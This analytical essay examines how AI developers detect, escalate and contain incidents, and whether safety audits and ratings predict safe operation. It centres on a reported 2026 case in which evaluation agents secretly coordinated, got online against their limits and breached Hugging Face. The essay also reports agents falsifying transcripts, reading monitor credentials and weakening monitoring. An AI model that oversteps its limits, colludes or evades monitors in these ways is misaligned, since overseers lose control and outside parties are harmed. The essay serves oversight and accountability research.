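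Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People make a series of small decisions that each look reasonable at the time, and come to treat as normal something that once violated their own standards. Most of the warning signs at NASA were ambiguous or had become routine, and they look much clearer in hindsight.

An assessor could look for the same drift at an AI developer by comparing how staff rated similar incidents a year apart. If they rated a model's unauthorised use of the internet as an emergency in January and a nuisance in December, the developer should be able to give a better reason for the change than that nothing bad happened. There may be one, since engineers also relax a standard when they learn that something is harmless. Until an accident happens, people inside the organisation can find it hard to tell drift from a justified change. Vaughan picked a case that ended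 in disaster, so her book can't show how often relaxed standards do no harm.

### Columbia's missing pictures

On 16 January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, and hit the shuttle's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and managers had begun to see the damage as something to repair after landing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell from it how badly the wing was damaged, so they wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

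In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced three requests for pictures. The head of the group that analysed launch films asked a manager in person on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager asked by phone, and Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, asked by email. Some managers approached the Defense Department. When Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, heard about this, she tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the pictures. She found nobody and had the request cancelled without asking the team assessing the damage. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but never sent it because he did not want to bypass his managers.

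The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that NASA had reversed its usual burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe, but in this case they had to show that it was unsafe. To do that, they needed pictures of the possible damage, which they couldn't get without first showing that the shuttle was unsafe.

Columbia broke up during its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. At the board's request, NASA studied whether the crew could have been saved. It concluded that launching another shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue them would have been risky but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early in the flight. Detection had taken a day, so whatever chance the crew had was lost afterwards, when the problem had to be escalated and managers had to decide what to do.

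### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its normal safeguards to measure the models' full capability. The agents were meant to work alone and without the internet, but they found a way to leave each other messages, got online and looked for ways to pass the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face.

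Most of what outsiders know about the people involved comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using a shared service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

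Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded that service and it failed. The next day another alert led to a formal security incident. Responders found that something had gained administrator-level control. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and, over two days, blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Responders had found the agents' message board eight days earlier, but the leaders of the response did not know about it or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board and regained internet access.

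The breach ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and on 17 July OpenAI got in touch as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged strange activity inside its own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Staff looking into it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same intruder.

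OpenAI blocked the evaluation that day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July they shut down one more version, which they had since found.

### Where the process failed

The table sorts these events by the first four steps of a response. Some entries are judgements that an inside investigator might change.

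| Dates | Detection | Escalation | Decision | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Worked | Failed | Not reached | Not reached |
| 27 June | Worked | Failed | Failed: the run continued | Not attempted |
| 4–7 July | Found the damage but missed the pattern | Failed: leaders did not know of the message board | Failed: evaluations resumed | Lasted about a day |
| 8–18 July | Failed | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
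| 19–29 July | Worked, through a separate intrusion | Worked | Worked | Slow: one version ran until 29 July |

OpenAI's staff or tools noticed the agents 46, 14 and six days before the breach began. A developer that judged its process by detection alone would have rated this record fairly well. The early warnings were the most useful, but they did not get through from one person to another.

The May entry is the least certain. If the team told nobody, OpenAI needed an easier way to report odd behaviour. If the team told a manager who did nothing, OpenAI needed a different manager or a rule requiring managers to reply. The technical report does not say whom the team told, if anyone, so outsiders can't tell which remedy was needed.

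On 27 June the responders correctly attributed the alert to a hacking test the agents were taking. Having a correct explanation probably made the alert easier to dismiss, much as familiarity with falling foam made the strike on Columbia look less urgent. Responders who know where an alert came from still have to ask whether the behaviour has gone beyond what anyone approved.

The July repair treated the damage as a technical fault. Staff closed the routes they had found and restarted the same tests, but the agents that would take them had the same reasons to look for another route. Dulac, Marais and Leveson's argument about control structures applies because the people enforcing the limits had an outdated understanding of what they were controlling.

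Normalisation of deviance may not explain all of this. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a *Time* article in which an unnamed OpenAI staffer said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. That statement and the June decision both fit Vaughan's theory. But the on-call staff may never have heard about the May observation, in which case they had no earlier deviance to get used to. Structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way an organisation's division of labour keeps information from people who need it, describes the events of early July better. The distinction matters because staff who have grown used to warnings need a stricter standard, but those who never received them need better communication.

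OpenAI could also have made the emergency less likely. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible by accident, and agents given them rarely stopped trying. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in some training runs, models had received rewards after using methods nobody intended. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, would reduce how often the incident team has to get everything right.

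### Warnings that reached the top

Unlike the May observation, the two employees' emails about poor monitoring, which Frenkel and colleagues reported in *The New York Times*, reached top executives. The executives pressed on so that the models would be released on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures in response, and that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and had asked about weaknesses in the kind of software it used to manage day-to-day safety.

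OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company was committed to safety, took every report seriously and had internal channels for raising safety issues. Pusateri also said OpenAI recognised that it needed to move faster on security and had slowed some of its AI development. In the published reply, Pusateri did not dispute that the exchange with the executives took place.

The employees were right on the specific point. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors it used on much of its other work did not run on the evaluations in this incident. If the emails are representative, the lapse was in the decision. Vaughan found a similar pressure at NASA, where the launch schedule shaped what engineers and managers thought was reasonable.

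The emails do not show how many other warnings the executives had received that month, or how many of those were mistaken. An assessor could ask for every written safety concern from the past year, with the date of each reply and the reasons given. When an executive rejects a warning, a written explanation of which risk they accepted and why is much more useful to an investigator than silence. Writing one might also have made these executives think harder about their decision.

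### The new rules

OpenAI's reforms address most of the human lapses. The company plans to list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, set a response for each level of severity, and name the teams that must take part. It will also settle who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

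NASA expected engineers who were worried about Columbia to prove that the shuttle was in danger. The 30-minute rule corrects this mistake by stopping the run unless somebody shows that the alert is false. It also suits unforeseen behaviour, because people can pause a model without understanding what it is doing.

It is less clear that the rule would have stopped the run on 27 June. The responders found an explanation during their investigation, and they could have cleared the alert by saying that a hacking test had produced hacking. Whether that makes an alert "false" depends on how OpenAI defines the word. The planned list of triggers should help, because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which the responders had found. OpenAI's other two examples of triggers are attempts to get round boundaries and circumvention of other companies' security. But all three happened in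 this incident, and behaviour unlike anything on the list may get too low a rating to page anyone, as happened when OpenAI's coding agents weakened internal monitoring.

The power to approve a restart may be as important as the power to stop. The people who resumed evaluations on 7 July seem to have believed the problem was fixed. A named approver would improve on this only if that person also saw the May observation and the June alert. OpenAI could require every restart request to include all unexplained behaviour recorded on the affected system in the previous three months. The approver would then be much less likely to miss a warning because eight days had passed and the responders had changed.

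Several of the reforms were still plans in August. The technical report lists them under "changes made", but says that OpenAI "is developing" the severity framework and that the protocol "will" clarify decision rights. The company was also still working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

In the first public test of the 30-minute rule, the escape of 20 September, staff stopped the run about two hours after the deadline. One failure doesn't establish a failure rate, but this one happened less than a month after OpenAI published the rule, when attention to it should have been highest.

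Vaughan's theory predicts that the rule will weaken further in ordinary use. Most alerts will turn out to be harmless, pausing will annoy researchers with deadlines, and responders will judge alerts false more quickly. OpenAI can check for this by having a second team do a blind review of a random sample of cleared alerts each month. The same kind of review would reveal slipping standards in old incident records.

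### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. It says this monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July.

The claim is plausible, partly because the agents did little to hide what they were doing. Some wrote in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised, and then carried on. More than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of the first message, so the monitor would have had many chances to catch one. If it had a 5% chance of catching each of 50 agents, and its misses were independent, it would have had a 92% chance of catching at least one. The misses would probably not have been independent, because the agents were discussing the same things in similar words, so the actual chance would probably have been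 lower. But with so many agents involved, even a fairly poor monitor could have detected the activity.

The September escape offers some support, because the monitor quickly raised its highest alert in a case its designers had not seen in advance. However, Frenkel and colleagues report that a retrospective review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected.

OpenAI's own test of the claim is weaker than it sounds. For its review of the July breach, the company used findings from the investigation to improve its monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. If the deployed version includes those improvements, its success on the July records is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of misconduct. A better test would use a mix of unfamiliar incidents and ordinary runs, and a monitor that nobody had adjusted for the purpose.

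Such a test would also have to count false alarms, because the person on call would have to pick out the alert that mattered from among them. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. A monitor that wrongly flagged one run in a thousand would raise 20 false alarms for every 20,000 harmless runs. Hacking tests make false alarms more likely, because even a well-behaved agent does suspicious things in them.

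Agents may also interfere with the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Axios reports that agents inside OpenAI's systems could read credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside assessors later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. A developer that counts a monitor and a sandbox (the isolated environment where agents run) as two separate safeguards should therefore check whether an agent that escapes the sandbox can also reach the monitor.

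Even if the claim is right, it concerns the step that had worked best. OpenAI had two weeks' notice from the June alert and kept the run going. An extra page on 10 July would have prevented the breach only if the people who received it had reacted differently from their colleagues in June. The new monitor can't ensure a different reaction, but the 30-minute rule might if staff follow it.

### How much one accident can prove

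The June decision is hard to excuse once the outcome is known. OpenAI seems to have been unsure how to judge it. Its technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary it published the same day says that they "should have".

A fair judgement of the decision to continue the run depends on how many similar alerts the on-call staff had cleared that spring without any harm following. Continuing looks like a serious misjudgement if they had cleared three, but if they had cleared three hundred, stopping for each one would have been a major disruption, and most engineers would probably have continued too. OpenAI has not published this figure or a comparable one for the May observation.

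Pausing evaluations in response to alarms might have been worthwhile even if many of the alarms were false. A hundred needless pauses of three hours each would hold up evaluations for a total of twelve and a half days. After the breach, OpenAI paused training of some of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Pausing one evaluation is also much less disruptive than pausing training, so the company could have made many mistaken pauses before they disrupted its work as much as one accident did.

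OpenAI could reduce hindsight bias with a blind test. It would take a hundred alerts from May to July, including the June alert, and remove the dates and anything that reveals what happened next. Engineers from another company who have not read the incident reports closely would say which runs they would have stopped. If they chose the June run and few others, the signal was clear enough to act on at the time. If they chose half of the runs or none, the fault lay more in the quality of the alerts than in the judgement of the person on call.

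A single accident also can't show whether OpenAI's processes were worse than its rivals'. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. METR's catalogue of 44 incidents would be a good source of comparisons if the companies also published how their staff responded to each one, including those where somebody stopped a run early and nothing more happened. Investigators seldom study such cases, although they may reveal more about which preparations work.

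### The limits of the outside inquiry

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits, to investigate the breach. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the inquiry to the week of the attack. METR gives a slightly different account, in which OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts the researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

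The inquiry was also limited to what the agents did and why. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned reforms. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. So no outsider has confirmed the account of the May observation, the advice on 27 June or the decision to resume testing, and almost every entry in the table of lapses relies on what OpenAI reported. Much of that account is embarrassing to OpenAI, which makes it more credible, but OpenAI could still have left out a more serious mistake.

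The researchers had other constraints too. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. METR could state whether OpenAI had removed something important, and it reports no such removals beyond those it describes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It admits it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction choices, but it stands by its conclusions. The records were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI models. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that these models were very credulous and often swayed by the reasoning of the agents they were examining.

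To its credit, OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, the second time to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. They saw more than a thousand complete records of what agents had done and thought. Few crash investigators get such detailed records from a machine, but the researchers had no comparable record of the people involved.

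The Columbia board had that record. It worked for almost seven months with a staff of more than 120, held over 200 formal interviews and read internal emails, including the one Rocha never sent. NASA set up the board itself, then changed its charter after critics questioned the board's independence. So an inquiry that begins at a company's invitation can become more independent if there is enough outside pressure.

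### METR's case for independent investigations

According to The Decoder's summary, METR proposed that AI companies keep a systematic log of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR's *Updates* page dates the proposal to 28 July, the day before its researchers' first visit.

Such an investigation would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, and whether the agents deceived people or would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause in the models' training and assess whether the developer's remedies would remove it. To do this, outsiders would need to run the models themselves, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. They might also want the developer to remove part of the training data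 and see whether the behaviour changes. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests that the basic facts could be published sooner after a narrower one.

The argument for independent investigation is that a company investigating itself has reasons to stop early. It may prefer to blame a technical fault it can fix rather than a senior manager's decision, and it knows what regulators and lawyers could do with the findings. In this case, the Alabama attorney general's office had already sent OpenAI a subpoena by the time the reports came out. Outsiders can also compare companies, which no developer can do from its own files.

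Independent investigators can be wrong, and they take up the time of staff who are trying to repair the damage. Developers also worry about confidential information reaching competitors. A more basic weakness is that METR still needs an invitation to investigate, so the developers with most to hide can refuse. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, urged companies and the government at a Senate hearing in September to share more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Disclosure would help outsiders choose which incidents to investigate, but developers could still refuse them access.

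The United States deals with these problems in aviation by law. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash whether or not the airline wants it to. Manufacturers and airlines supply engineers who know the aircraft, but the board writes the conclusions. Parties to a lawsuit for damages cannot use the board's report as evidence, which gives companies less reason to be guarded. AI developers could work under a similar arrangement, although the investigators would need secure access to models that a company may consider its most valuable property.

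METR's list of questions is mainly about models. An inquiry into OpenAI's safety processes would also have to find out whom the May team told, what the on-call staff knew about it on 27 June, and who agreed to restart the tests on 7 July.

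## Whether audits and ratings predict safe operation

Auditors can ask many of the questions an accident investigator would ask, before an accident happens. In a process audit, they examine how an organisation runs its safety processes rather than its models' outputs. Companies and lawmakers now expect a lot from these audits of AI developers. In other industries, some audits have made work safer, while others have mostly improved documentation.

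### Three levels of audit

A hypothetical developer has a single escalation channel, a button in its engineers' software that pages a responder with the power to stop any model. Company policy gives the responder 15 minutes to answer.

An auditor can begin with the design by reading the policy and asking whether the escalation channel would work if everyone followed the rules. The policy may let engineers raise an alarm only for behaviour on a list, which excludes anything nobody foresaw. It may also not require anyone else to be paged if the responder sleeps through the alarm.

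The auditor tests implementation by checking whether what the policy describes exists. This involves opening each team's software, pressing the button and phoning the people on the rota. The contractors' version may have no button, or one of the responders may have left the company.

To test operating effectiveness, meaning whether the channel worked over a period, the auditor might draw a random sample of 40 pages sent to responders in the past six months and check the timestamps. If responders answered 34 of them on time, the estimated success rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 94%. But this sample leaves out the occasions when people should have pressed the button and didn't, which the auditor can find only through an independent search of the logs.

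Accountants already make these distinctions. In the United States, a "type 1" report on a company's security controls covers their design and whether they were in place on a particular date, while a "type 2" report also covers how they operated over several months. Auditors commonly test about 25 instances of a frequent control. By the calculation used for drill records without failures, a control that passes all 25 tests could still have a failure rate of 11%.

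Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop them helping anyone build a biological weapon in May 2025. For the next eleven months, until April 2026, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor who reviewed only the design could have approved it, because the failure was in the implementation. Sending a single forbidden request through a contractor's account would probably have revealed the gap.

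### Inspections and injuries

The best evidence that inspections improve safety comes from California, where state inspectors chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not inspected. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the injuries cost 26% less. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment. The fall in cost makes it more likely that safety improved, and not just that workers claimed for fewer injuries, because expensive injuries are hard to hide.

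In 2023, the same three researchers found a similar effect in a federal programme. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. They estimated that inspectors could have prevented more than twice as many by visiting the sites where an inspection would help most.

These inspectors could see an unguarded saw and fine the owner for it. A process audit is less direct. Its closest equivalent in this research is certification under OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace safety that has since been replaced by ISO 45001. In 2024 Kala Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel compared certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones. Workplaces that sought a certificate already had fewer injuries than others, and after certification their injuries fell by about a further fifth. So certification did predict safety, partly because managers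 who already cared about safety were more likely to seek it. Certificates were not assigned at random, so other improvements made at the same time may have contributed to the later fall in injuries.

Hospital accreditation seems to predict less. In 2018, Miranda Lam and colleagues studied more than four million older patients at 4,400 American hospitals. Among patients with medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at hospitals with independent accreditation and 10.6% at hospitals that only a state agency had reviewed. Among surgical patients, 2.4% died in both groups.

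Auditors can also change what they are trying to measure. In 2017 Michael Barnett and colleagues compared patients admitted to hospital during unannounced accreditation visits with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of patients admitted during the visits had died, compared with 7.21% of the others. In large teaching hospitals the figures were 5.93% and 6.41%. Staff were apparently more careful during inspections, so an inspector who took that week as typical would have rated the hospital too highly. Auditors of an AI developer could address this problem by taking most of their sample from before they announced their visit.

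### Choosing and paying the auditor

In Gujarat, India, many polluting factories must have a private auditor measure their emissions. The factory used to choose and pay its auditor, so an honest auditor risked losing the customer. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in 473 factories and published the results in 2013. In a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some measurements without warning. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

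Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

The trial gives good evidence that auditors' incentives affect both what they report and how the factories respond. It can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because all three were introduced together. The auditors were measuring something physical, which a second technician could measure again, whereas two people judging whether an AI incident team is ready could honestly disagree.

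Extra inspections had much less effect. In a second experiment in Gujarat, which Duflo and colleagues published in 2018, the regulator inspected a random group of factories more than twice as often as the others. Inspectors cited more violations in this group, but average pollution did not fall significantly. The extra visits did not uncover more of the extreme polluters or lead to more of the expensive penalties. An AI developer could likewise have outside assessors on site all year without becoming safer, if ignoring them has no consequences for the company.

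### Good audits before bad accidents

In a 2024 paper titled "Audit masquerade", Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined 327 corrective actions from 71 safety audits. They found that the actions mostly corrected paperwork, such as a missing signature or an out-of-date form, and seldom dealt with a serious hazard. They did not count later accidents, and correcting paperwork can matter a great deal, for example when the outdated form is the emergency phone list. Still, an assessor should be wary of a developer that has closed many audit findings by editing documents.

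In July 1988, 167 people died after an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. Day-shift workers had removed a safety valve from a pump. The permit system should have warned the night shift but didn't, and they started the pump. Company staff had monitored the permits regularly without reporting serious trouble, and managers took the lack of bad news to mean that all was well. A government inspector had visited the platform about a week before the explosion. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, thought the inspection so superficial that it was of little use as a test of safety.

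Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, managers had learned from audits and a consultant's survey about neglected equipment and workers who feared for their lives. BP did not correct enough of these problems. Better auditors might have helped on Piper Alpha, but at Texas City BP already had the findings, and someone needed the power to make it act on them.

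Texas City also weakens the case for relying on the favourable studies. In 2004 the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history. Most studies of inspections use injuries such as falls and cuts because they are common enough to count, but these may have little to do with whether a tower of petrol overflows. An AI developer could similarly improve its handling of everyday misbehaviour without getting better at stopping an agent that attacks another company.

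Like other accident research, these two cases show how an audit can fail without giving any idea how often that happens.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that nobody could have carried out. The oil industry in Alaska had a plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels, although nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from a spill that large in open water. When the tanker Exxon Valdez lost about 260,000 barrels in 1989, the barge with the response equipment was out of service for repairs and took more than twice as long to arrive as the plan allowed. Clarke thought such plans reassure the public, and often the planners too, by treating an enormous emergency as a larger version of a small one.

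An auditor can look for this by asking which parts of a plan anyone has ever carried out. A developer may have stopped a single agent many times, but that is poor support for a plan to stop a thousand agents that are helping each other, or a model that has copied itself to somebody else's computers.

### Preparedness scores and Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic provided a rare test of a preparedness rating. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on areas such as laboratories, surveillance, emergency plans and health care. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both countries then had very high death tolls.

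Early studies found either no useful relationship between a country's score and its reported deaths, or more deaths in countries with higher scores. But those comparisons were seriously flawed, because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 killed far more old people than young ones. High-scoring countries also record a larger share of their deaths. A country that records 900 of its 1,000 deaths per million people appears to have done much worse than one that records 200 of its 2,000, even though its actual death rate is half as high.

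Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems in 2023 by using estimates of all excess deaths and adjusting for age. They found that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths, though the United States remained a clear exception. A large 2022 study in *The Lancet* also adjusted for age and other differences, but found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. It did find fewer infections where people trusted their government and each other.

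The reanalysis is enough to reject the popular view that the index was worthless, or even ranked countries backwards. It doesn't show whether preparation saved the lives, because countries that score well are also richer, and excess deaths in countries with poor records are estimates. The index was certainly a bad guide to individual countries. Its makers could count laboratories and plans in 2019, but they had no good way to predict whether national leaders would use them in time.

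### Ratings of AI developers

AI developers are even harder to rate, because outsiders see so little of what they do. GuideLight's grades of August 2026 measure what companies disclose, not how well their safety processes work. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led five of six categories, partly because it was relatively transparent. OpenAI led in risk assessment. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI received failing grades.

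Anthropic's missing filters became public the month after that index. The ranking could still be right, since other developers may have worse gaps that they never looked for or never published. But a customer couldn't have learned from the top grade that a safeguard had been off for most of a year. A rating that rewards openness should help in the long run by giving companies a reason to publish their lapses, as long as the raters don't then mark them down for it.

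Nobody is likely to find out soon whether these grades predict accidents. Suppose developers with poor grades have a 20% chance of a serious accident each year, and those with good grades have a 10% chance. A study would need about 200 company-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten developers, that would take 40 years. Researchers could get results much sooner by comparing the grades with how well each company's staff perform in unannounced drills, or with the share of planted alerts that reach someone who can act.

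### Arguments that a system is safe

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often have to write an assurance case as well as pass an audit. An assurance case is an argument that supports a main claim, such as "this aircraft is safe enough to fly", with smaller claims and evidence. An auditor can then challenge each part separately.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, want AI developers to adopt a strict form of this, in which people actively search for doubts that could overturn the argument. They point out that software-related accidents in modern aircraft have all come from requirements that overlooked a hazard, and none from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

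If the same is true of incident teams, an auditor who checks only whether staff follow the procedure is checking the part least likely to cause a disaster. All three levels of audit can miss this. A developer's channel could be well designed for the incidents on its list, available in every team's software and quick to respond at two in the morning, while the list leaves out the behaviour that matters.

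Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the aviation approach is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because developers don't know where customers will use them or understand in detail how they work. They suggest adding simpler safeguards around the model, much as engineers can protect a reactor by monitoring a few pressures, temperatures and flows without modelling the whole core. They are unimpressed by the AI safety frameworks they examined. Those frameworks gather evidence by weak methods, such as having people try to provoke bad behaviour, and fix problems by adjusting the same model, so safety still depends on the model itself.

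Assurance cases can become fantasy documents too. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the contractor had left 40% of the hazards in the aircraft's safety case "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The independent adviser had approved the work without reading the contractor's reports. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as a formality.

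Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has some of the structure of an assurance case. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings makes eight main claims, including that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment did exist, the company would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The difference in wording matters because the second claim depends on an incident team dealing with the unforeseen. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance that such misalignment exists and nobody stops the harm is then 0.4%. If the first figure is really 10%, the result is 4%. Raising the chance of prevention to 90% would bring that down to 1%, so better preparation reduces the risk most if misalignment is more likely than claimed. These percentages are only illustrations, but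 writing down real ones would let an auditor see how much the argument depends on each claim.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that part of the report for METR in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples in the confidential version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

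The statement "METR agrees that risk is low" is misleading on its own, because two companies could get the same verdict for different reasons. One might be able to stop a dangerous model, while the other might not have built one yet. The second company's verdict would no longer hold once it built a model capable enough to be dangerous.

The review mostly covered what auditors call design. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It made no cuts, and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but readers still have to take more on trust because the company held a veto.

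METR had much better access for its next review, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and also interviewed employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the speed-up, though METR was free to disclose that.

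Preparing for an audit may also expose failures that an organisation's own checks have missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. The reviewers had not yet read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This is a single case, but finding a missed incident is more useful than correcting paperwork.

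Some reviews mainly correct the document. After reviewing the February edition of the risk report, METR (2026) published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text accordingly. An accurate report helps the people who rely on it, but an assessor would still want to know what else changed at the company.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. Goodfire will analyse models while they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

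Apollo Research has the longest assignment whose length has been published. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether it would be visible in the models' reasoning.

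Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

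These assessments could provide a lot of evidence about detection, but they seem likely to provide much less about escalation and decision, where OpenAI's response failed before the Hugging Face breach. To trace a warning through a company, an auditor has to read what staff wrote to each other and ask them what happened next. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That requirement would discourage the sort of person who saw an agent misbehave in May and wasn't sure whom to tell.

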